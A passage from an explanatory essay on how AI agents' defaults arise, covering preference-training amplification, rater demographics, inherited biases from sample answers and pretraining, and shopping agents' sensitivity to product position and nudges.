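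Later work makes the exponential result less alarming. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces it to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. When the two match, standard training with a cap on rewards comes within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. A developer can therefore avoid the worst cases by having raters compare the starting model's own answers. All these figures are bounds for imagined populations, not estimates of what actual users lose. They also concern averages, so a traveller with unusual tastes can still get a terrible booking when distortion is low.

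### What training does to a known mixture of opinions

The calculations so far assume perfect training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in real models by training them on opinions mixed in known proportions. They took multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions on party, 156 on education and 104 on religion. They trained on half of each set, with 25 rewordings of every question, and held out the other half.

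For each comparison, Liu and colleagues built eleven training sets. One group supplied 0% of the answers in the first, 10% in the second and so on up to 100%, and the other group supplied the rest. They trained three base models, which had learned only to predict text: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Training used three methods in five sequences:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the answers.
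- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one, without a reward model.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers, scores them, and makes the ones that score above average more likely.

Every sequence began with SFT, and all stages before the last used an even mixture. The researchers then counted how often a model's answers matched each group's, leaving out answers that matched neither. Amplification is the larger group's share of the model's counted answers minus its share of the training set. For example, when 60% of the training answers were Democratic, 72% of Llama-3.1-8B's counted answers after SFT alone matched the Democrats', an amplification of 12 percentage points.

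| Training sequence | Average amplification on questions covered in training |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15 points |
| SFT, then DPO | 17 points |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9 points |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 points |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 13 points |

The averages cover all three models, all three comparisons and the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. Of the 45 combinations of sequence, model and comparison, 44 showed amplification. The exception was Qwen on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO, which fell about 6 points short of its mixture. On questions left out of training, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but in 43 of the 45 combinations they leaned less than the mixture did.

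Part of the amplification comes from how Liu and colleagues measured it. They recorded only each model's most probable option, so a model that had learned a 60:40 split perfectly would be recorded as choosing the 60% option every time. When they used the full probabilities, the amplification shrank, especially for SFT, but did not disappear. The first measure is arguably more relevant to agents, because an agent booking a flight has to choose one.

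Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering followed the mixture much more closely. They still learned the larger group's opinions, but they mostly stopped exaggerating them.

A lean was sometimes hard to undo. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture removed it from every model tested, but DPO on an even mixture left most of it in place. After some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture brought the model back to neutral. Two developers could therefore train on the same final data and get different defaults because their models' earlier training differed.

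Leanings also spread from one model to another. Liu and colleagues took pairs of trained Llama models that leaned in opposite directions and had each answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, with no opinion questions included. They then trained three smaller student models on those answers. The teachers in a pair were 63 points apart on average, and their students differed in the same direction, but by only 1.5 to 5.6 points on the covered questions. A model trained on another model's answers may thus pick up slight preferences that nobody in the developer's own data expressed.

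Amplification persisted despite changes of random seed, a fivefold addition of ordinary test questions, and the use of starting models that had already learned to follow instructions. More troublingly, when the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order, the models' leanings usually reversed too, so the models had partly learned to favour positions in the list rather than opinions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training exaggerates majorities than that it teaches values. It also used models far smaller than those behind today's leading agents, and answers about public issues rather than purchases.

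### A preference that no rater holds

Pooling raters' judgements can produce a default that no rater would have chosen. Suppose three raters judge plane tickets. The first would pay extra for a nonstop flight and a refundable fare, the second for a nonstop flight and a checked bag, and the third for a refundable fare and a checked bag. If they compare tickets that differ in one feature at a time, each feature wins by two votes to one. The agent learns to pay for all three features, so it picks the most expensive ticket, which every rater would have turned down.

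A reward model fitted to raters' comparisons can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every rater prefers the same one. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that this happens for some sets of answers and raters when the model computes every score as a weighted sum of the same features. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so a strong pattern in the other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous preference on one pair. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

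Gölz and colleagues describe the reward model as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose tastes would best explain everyone's ratings. This changes how we should read premise 3. Raters shape the default as voters shape an election result, so a rater may dislike the default they helped produce. Even a developer with no opinion about tickets also shapes the default by choosing the penalty, the pool of answers and how to record disagreement.

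### Is pooling what a shared product should do?

A developer could reply that millions of people use the same model, so a shared product needs a compromise most of them can accept. The flight example supports this, because always booking A would give 40% of travellers their last choice, while booking B would give nobody theirs. Oko and colleagues' work also supports it, since well-run preference training comes close to the best guarantee available for users on average.

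The reply is convincing where everyone has to live with the same result, as with a rule about which requests the model refuses. With flights, though, an agent can book A for one traveller and B for the next. A compromise between them is useful only while the agent can't tell which traveller it is serving, so the case for pooling weakens as the agent learns more about the user. Even when the agent can't tell, the compromise is a good guess only if the raters resemble the users, which depends on whom the developer recruits. And where a few users have much more to lose than the rest, as with the Pell Grant, the pooled answer fails those few.

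### Methods that keep the disagreement

Raising the penalty until the model reproduces the raters' 60:40 split is the simplest way to preserve it, but this does little for users. If 60% of users prefer flight A and 40% prefer flight B, as the raters did, an agent that always books A suits 60% of them. An agent that randomly books A 60% of the time and B the rest suits only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Varying the bookings helps when the agent can match them to each user's preference.

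Nash learning from human feedback doesn't score answers on a single scale. It searches for a model whose answers raters would prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per rater. Nash learning also handles cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If three equal groups of raters produce such a cycle, the model gives each answer a third of the time. But the method doesn't protect minorities. In the flight example, A beats both rivals, so without a penalty Nash learning would always book A, even though 40% rank it last.

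Developers can also ask each rater for more than one comparison. With only one, they can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split between two camps with strong preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough, under some assumptions about how tastes vary. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly she feels.

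Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the simplest version, each answer has a mean and a spread, and the chance of preferring one answer to another follows the same formula that Mazeika and colleagues used for models' own choices. A wide spread indicates that hidden context matters. The researchers tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected the conflict without anyone labelling it.

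They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The cautious version of one model did so for 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two points lower. An AI travel agent could instead use a wide spread in the scores for nonrefundable fares as a reason to ask the traveller before buying one.

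## Who the raters are and how far it shows

Developers have published little about their raters, and most of what they have published is several years old. Researchers have begun to measure how much it matters whose ratings a model learns from.

### The raters on record

The raters for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, are among the best documented. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge the model's answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). They came through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that 19 of them answered an anonymous survey. Three-quarters of those 19 were under 35, men and women were fairly balanced, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI put the share of instructions in the dataset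 that were in English at about 96%, but thought the true figure might be 99% or higher. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) records that the raters for OpenAI's earlier research on summaries were more likely to be White and American.

OpenAI selected these contractors partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Applicants ranked answers that the researchers had also ranked, and the company looked for roughly 75% agreement. Raters hired this way pass on some of the researchers' preferences along with their own, which blurs premise 3's distinction between raters and developers. OpenAI further limited the raters' discretion with written instructions. For the final evaluations, for instance, it instructed them not to assume that "football" means the American game. In borderline cases, though, raters had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from an assistant,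 so their own preferences still affected the rankings.

Anthropic gave its early raters more freedom. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the company invited American workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and later added freelancers from Upwork. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic judged them mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and largely let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. Its researchers agreed with the raters' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The tastes of these few raters therefore had more room to influence the data.

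*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an attempt to hear from more people. Its researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers from a range of countries, including samples that matched the British and American censuses, and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with language models. Every rating carries an anonymous identifier linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe, is larger and mostly not in English. They compare the three collections as follows:

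| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English | Balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | Subsets for the US and UK |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | Subsets for the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |

PRISM and Community Alignment are research datasets, and their careful sampling is no guide to whom developers recruit for their commercial models.

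### Who rates answers now

Much less is publicly known about who rates the agents people use in 2026. OpenAI discloses few details, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that by January 2024 ChatGPT's users in 193 countries could also give feedback. They are a far wider group than 40 contractors, but presumably over-represent people inclined to use feedback buttons. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) points out that public preference datasets rarely describe their raters in as much detail as PRISM does.

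Different people may also be doing the rating now. Meta paid Community Alignment's raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If a developer hires doctors to judge medical answers and engineers to judge code, the 2022 survey doesn't describe its raters. Outsiders know little about how the leading developers divide the work among ordinary raters, experts and AI systems.

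Some of the raters are language models. Anthropic, for example, has a model rank responses using its constitution, without human raters. Ratings attributed to people may also be partly a model's work, since professional annotators already use language models to speed up their jobs, according to *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024). When a model does the rating, it matters whose judgements its ratings resemble.

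### Which groups models resemble

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made the best-known attempt to find out. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American surveys, a collection they called OpinionQA, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their measure of alignment is the average, over all questions, of

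1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and W is the average number of steps along the scale by which one set of answers must move to match the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. If everyone in a group picks the first of four answers and the model always picks the second, the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model that had learned only to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

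| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model without feedback training gave answers closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003, which had feedback training, was closest to liberals and the well-off. But text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less well than the other model did. It leaned liberal because its match with liberals had fallen by less than its match with conservatives. Part of the fall came from the model often putting more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even though people within any group disagree.

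The new lean fits what OpenAI had published about InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and educated and included almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that the raters caused it, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for the models it sold. The link is uncertain for other reasons too. Many of InstructGPT's raters lived in Southeast Asia, and a comparison with groups of Americans cannot detect their influence. AI21's feedback-trained model kept roughly the same profile as models without such training, and text-davinci-003 itself sided with conservatives on religion.

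Later studies compared models with people who had rated texts for offensiveness or hate speech. Alipour and colleagues combined five such datasets, with about 219,000 ratings, and had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the same texts. The models agreed more closely with women in four datasets and with men in the fifth. The only consistent difference was that the models matched White raters more closely than Black raters, and the size of that gap varied a great deal. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation was 0.47 with White raters and 0.42 with Black raters in one dataset, and 0.66 and 0.41 in another.

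Some of these differences arise from how researchers hand out the work. If one group receives more texts that everyone finds hard to judge, models will match that group's labels less often. Models also match raters who take offence easily more often than other raters, and a dataset may include more of these raters from one group than from another. Alipour and colleagues therefore tried to predict whether a model and a rater would give the same label. A statistical model that used only the rater's gender and ethnicity and the dataset had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means that these factors don't improve the prediction. Adding the label itself, the difficulty of the text, the rater's sensitivity and the rater's agreement with others in the same group raised it to 0.213. After these adjustments, ethnicity still made a small difference.

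In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked at cases in which a model gives a label that no human rater chose. From these cases they built a profile of an imaginary rater for each of four small open models, and compared it with the profiles of real people who had judged offensive comments. They then calculated the share of each demographic group that was among the quarter of raters most similar to the model. If the model resembled all groups equally, each share would be about 25%. With profiles built from three other datasets, the share was 21–22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 28–29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. These figures hardly varied between models, although two came from Meta and two from Alibaba.

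Lai and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models share a bias from the text they first learned to predict. The similarity might also come from the method, which reduces each rater to three numbers. When the researchers built the profiles from the same dataset as the human raters, the figure for the young African men ranged from 13% to 27% across models. These men were the largest group of raters, so Lai and colleagues infer that recruiting more raters from a group will not by itself bring models closer to it. But none of the four models had trained on these people's ratings in the experiment, so it did not test what effect such training would have.

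### Training on one group's ratings

An experimenter can settle the question of cause by changing only whose ratings a model learns from. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to gender-related questions on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They estimated that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

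Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on one group's ratings at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was also about 5 points. Training on women's ratings rather than men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. These effects were limited to the quality that the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

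"Higher" here means scored higher by GPT-4o mini, which graded the trained models' answers. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the groups disagreed about emotional awareness itself, and a scorer with the conservatives' idea of it might have ranked the models differently. The result is good evidence that the groups' ratings produce different models, but weaker evidence that one group's ratings produce better ones.

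These figures also compare extremes, because each model was trained on ratings from only one side. Suppose 70% of a developer's raters are liberal and 30% are conservative, and the effect is proportional to each group's share. Emotional awareness would be only about 1 point higher than with an even split. The actual change could be larger, since Liu and colleagues found that training tends to exaggerate majorities.

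Technical choices made more difference. Most of the answers had drawn conflicting ratings, and Ali and colleagues tried five ways of dealing with the conflict:

| What the model trained on | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| The average rating for each answer | 22.9 points |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 points |
| One rater's rating | 14.6 points |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

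Keeping every rating instead of taking the majority vote improved the result by 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The extra data cannot fully explain this improvement, because averaging worked almost as well and leaves only one rating per answer, as a majority vote does. When models were trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, while group relative policy optimisation reduced it by 2.

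### Making the raters representative

If the mix of raters matters at all, a developer could correct it. Sana and colleagues did this with PRISM's raters by borrowing from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by a lottery designed to produce a cross-section of the public. Their lottery draws panels of 145 raters that match American adults on seven characteristics, such as age, education and religion. In one version, a model trains only on the ratings of a single panel. In another, it trains on everyone's, and minimises

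Σ πᵢLᵢ / Σ πᵢ

where Lᵢ is the model's average error on rater i's comparisons and πᵢ is the chance that the lottery picks that rater. If the lottery would pick one rater 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, the first counts twelve times as much.

To test the results, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. They generated 3,000 questions from them, and GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the principles. The reweighted model beat a model trained on the unweighted ratings 52% of the time, barely above chance. The model trained on the single panel beat it 62% of the time.

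The larger figure may have causes other than better representation. Sana and colleagues prove that reweighting is equivalent, on average, to training on panels from the lottery. Both methods aim at the same cross-section of the public, so representation alone does not explain why one did so much better. The researchers drew only one panel for the main experiment, and it may have been a lucky draw. Training repeatedly on a small dataset also changed the model more, although the panel still came first when the researchers shortened its training. Even the 52% has two possible causes, because the reweighting also stopped prolific raters from counting for more than others. The panel had the right proportions of ages and religions for the United States, but only 56 of its 145 members lived there.

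### Raters can choose only from what they see

Even a perfectly representative panel can only choose among the answers a model has written. Zhang and colleagues tested whether those answers differ enough for people's disagreements to show. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four answers to differ in values. In some sets, these ranged from religious and traditional to secular, and in others from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

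In every country, people's preferences were spread across both scales. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers in Hindi shifted towards tradition and security.

When raters choose among answers that models wrote, they can't express a preference for a kind of answer that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a religious rater picks the best of them, and her choice is recorded as a preference for that secular answer. Likewise, a rater who would accept a long layover to save $300 can't show it if every itinerary has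 one short stop.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced PRISM's human choices with those of an AI judge that always favoured one value, such as tradition, and trained two Llama models on the results. Although the judge was consistent, training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, barely moved the Llama models towards that value. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". Models trained on choices among those answers beat their untrained versions in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, according to the same judge. A developer who recruits a wide range of people but shows them near-identical answers therefore wastes much of the effort.

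### Preference datasets contradict one another

The setting also affects what raters reward. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven preference datasets. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, such as a joke or a bulleted list, and had a language model describe each one. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

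The sharpest conflict is over refusals. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, the public name of Anthropic's early data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowers that chance by 14 points. The same person might penalize a refusal in one setting and reward it in the other, because the tasks were different. Visitors to LMArena generally want an answer to their own question. For part of the HH-RLHF data, Anthropic's workers were trying to provoke harmful answers and had instructions to mark the more harmful one.

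Some of these patterns affect how agents fill gaps in a request. In HH-RLHF, an answer that gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question is 7 points more likely to win. A model trained on those ratings would learn to guess what the user wants, which is convenient when the guess is right but harmful when the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket based on a wrong one. In Community Alignment, answers that suggest lesser-known places are 7 points less likely to win. A travel agent trained on the ratings of people who like famous sights would be less likely to suggest a small town, even to a user who would have loved it.

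Developers often train a single reward model on a mix of such datasets, including their conflicts. They can also edit the ratings. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons made by LMArena's visitors and tested its judgement of unsafe answers. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then reversed up to 1,000 comparisons in which visitors had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and accuracy rose to 46.2% without hurting the model's other abilities. The edits changed the model's judgements without any change in the raters or their demographics.

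### Why a demographic category says little about a person

In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, ratings had a large effect on models, but which demographic group supplied them had a small effect. Premise 3 is therefore right that raters shape an agent's defaults. But the fact that young Americans or liberals rated the answers doesn't show that a default is what those groups want.

One reason is that members of a group disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group they trained on. A model trained only on women's ratings therefore still learns a compromise among women who disagree.

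Differences between groups can also be real but useless for guessing what one person wants. Suppose that 65% of women and 55% of men would pay extra for a refundable ticket, and that an agent has equal numbers of male and female users. With no information about a user, the agent should guess "refundable", and it will be right 60% of the time. Knowing the user's sex would not improve its guesses, because "refundable" is still the better guess for both. To do better, it would need information that separates people who would pay extra from those who wouldn't.

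Predictions based on group labels can even be the opposite of what raters prefer. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although about 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that the raters rejected this advice because they had asked about something else, not because they were hostile to the environment.

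*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge whether short texts were fair and to note which parts of their background had influenced each judgement. These parts changed from one text to the next, and some workers reasoned from other people's positions instead of their own. The study is small, and people are sometimes wrong about why they reached a judgement, but the findings fit the low agreement within groups. For example, a traveller may think about refunds as the parent of a child who is often ill and about layovers as someone with a bad back, but neither fact appears on a form that asks for age, gender and country.

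## Defaults from training text, sample answers and model quirks

Agents have strong tendencies about which corner of a web page to buy from and which programming language to use when the user names none, though nobody pays raters to decide either. If many defaults are like these, neither raters nor developers made many of the choices attributed to them in premise 3. The defaults may instead come from the sample answers that a model imitates before it learns from any rating, from the text it first learned to predict, or from quirks that nobody intended.

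### Sample answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' positions on contested topics changed during training. Their 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", came from PRISM's conversations and covered 11 topics. At intervals during training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates over a topic gives three probabilities that sum to 1, and a drift is a change in one of them. If the probability of support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift is 0.15.

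The researchers took two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 that had learned only to predict text, and trained them on one of two public sets of sample answers. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that a language model generated. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutrality on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. These results match the datasets, since on the topics tested, 72.3% of the WildChat sample was neutral and 67% of the Alpaca sample was supportive.

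Both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions, but models trained on them also picked up views on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A developer that trains on WildChat therefore inherits a default from another company's model, much as the student models in Liu and colleagues' study picked up slight leanings from their teachers. This weakens premise 3 less than it seems to, because GPT-3.5 probably owed some of its caution to OpenAI's raters. The inherited default may therefore still reflect raters' preferences, though these are a different company's raters, who were judging a different product.

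Further training on ordinary preference data then changed the models' stances rather little. The researchers used two popular preference datasets and three training methods. On one of the datasets, the models' stances on abortion moved by at most 0.13. The researchers call the effects "minimal", but two of the methods raised support on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27. They attribute the small effects to the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets, which mostly express similar values and differ in length, tone or style. Near-identical answers limited training in the same way in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

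To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. The results now depended on the method:

- Direct preference optimisation produced a drift of 0.53 towards support for immigration when the preferred answers were supportive. When they were opposed, it moved the model only part of the way, because the sample answers had left little opposition to build on.
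- SimPO, a variant that stops pushing once the preferred answer is far enough ahead, produced a drift of 0.15 towards support.
- Proximal policy optimisation, which uses a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, hardly changed anything. A weaker penalty allowed larger drifts.

If no rater saw two itineraries with different refund terms, the agent's default on refunds probably comes from the sample answers or from something earlier in training.

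Sample answers also seem to matter a great deal in at least one family of leading models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had learned only to predict text and trained them on Gemini's sample answers alone. These versions scored much like the finished models on a range of safety tests, which the researchers had not expected. However, safety tests don't show where a preference for short layovers comes from. A developer may also use ratings to decide which sample answers to keep.

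### What a model learns before anyone rates it

Raters' judgements also pass through a reward model, which has biases of its own. Developers usually make one by retraining an existing language model to give scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

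The pattern held across 54 variations of the question. When the question asked for something good, Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual goals, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". Llama-based models had an average of 2.33 words about individual goals among their ten highest-scoring words, and Gemma-based models had none.

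Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the underlying language models by rearranging the formula for preference training. If training with a reward r turns a starting model p into a trained model q, then, apart from a constant,

r(y) = λ × ln(q(y) / p(y))

where λ is again the strength of the penalty. The formula works for almost any two models, so one can treat Llama as if it were Gemma after further training and calculate the reward that would explain the change. The ratio can be enormous for words that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

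score(y) = ½ × (p(y) + q(y)) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

A word with a 10% chance under Gemma and a 40% chance under Llama would score 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. Among about 85,500 words and fragments scored for the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" ranked second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

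The difference reappeared and persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on preference data of varying source and amount. Two developers could therefore buy identical ratings and end up with reward models that favour different answers. This evidence comes from one-word answers, which are very different from a task like booking a flight. The differences were also of medium size, so ratings still matter a lot, but they modify leanings that the reward model already had.

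Programming is closer to what agents do for their users. For *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues asked eight models to write the first code for five projects, without specifying a language. They chose projects that need speed or close control of memory, such as a trading platform, for which programmers would usually pick C, C++ or Rust over Python. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust.

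The models were just as conservative about libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. In a separate set of tasks, they used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. They often used pandas, a library for handling tables, and never Polars, a newer alternative that was gaining popularity faster. These choices have advantages, since users can easily find help with Python and pandas. All eight models are now old, and Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that coding agents working on existing projects use a wider range of libraries.

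The cause is uncertain. Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, until 2024, so an even sample of public code would be less lopsided than the models' choices. Twist and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models' developers favoured Python when they assembled the training text or in later training. If so, the developers shaped the default, perhaps without thinking about trading platforms.

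Defaults learned from training text may still carry the preferences of the people who wrote it, even if those people were never raters. That is plausible for an agent that learned to avoid layovers from travellers who complained about them. It is less plausible for a default to Python, because most people who wrote Python code were not building trading platforms. When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the models used most in only 7 of 40 cases, and some models left Python off the list. The models had apparently learned from the text which languages suit the job, but still used the familiar one.

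### Where a product sits on the page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what influences an agent's purchases. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The researchers told the agent that the user had no particular requirements and asked it for something that would suit a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

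In the model they fitted to the results, each product has a utility U, which adds up the effects of its position, price and other features. The chance that the agent picks product j is

e^U(j) / Σ e^U(k)

where the sum runs over all eight products. If the products were identical, an agent that ignored position would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The fitted effects imply these chances instead, from left to right:

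| Agent | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's utility, and the price contributes −1.623 × ln(price). A seller whose product moves into the top row could therefore charge about 2.1 times as much (e^(1.224/1.623)) without losing sales. The multiple is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and about 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

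Telling the agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce its effect. When the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's favoured row switched from the bottom to the top.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models pairs of products in separate browser tabs. In some trials, one product had an extra line such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen when both products had the same rating and price.

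| Agent | Agent saw it first | It carried the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +93 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −47 | +56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −24 | +56 |
| GPT-5 | −5 | +53 |
| o3 | −4 | +48 |

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the product it saw first. The order effects for GPT-5 and o3 were small and could be due to chance, but both models responded strongly to the extra line. The researchers did not give people these matched pairs, but on pairs whose ratings and prices differed, the line added 10 points for 30 human participants, 13 for GPT-5 and 37 for Claude Sonnet 4.

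### What the shop suggests

Lines like "best seller" are nudges, features of a page that steer a choice without removing any option. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested several kinds in a game. Players chose among baskets of prizes worth different numbers of points, and spent points to see how many of each prize a basket held. In some rounds, the game offered one basket as the default, which people chose 88% of the time. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku almost always chose it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not make them reliably resistant to nudges.

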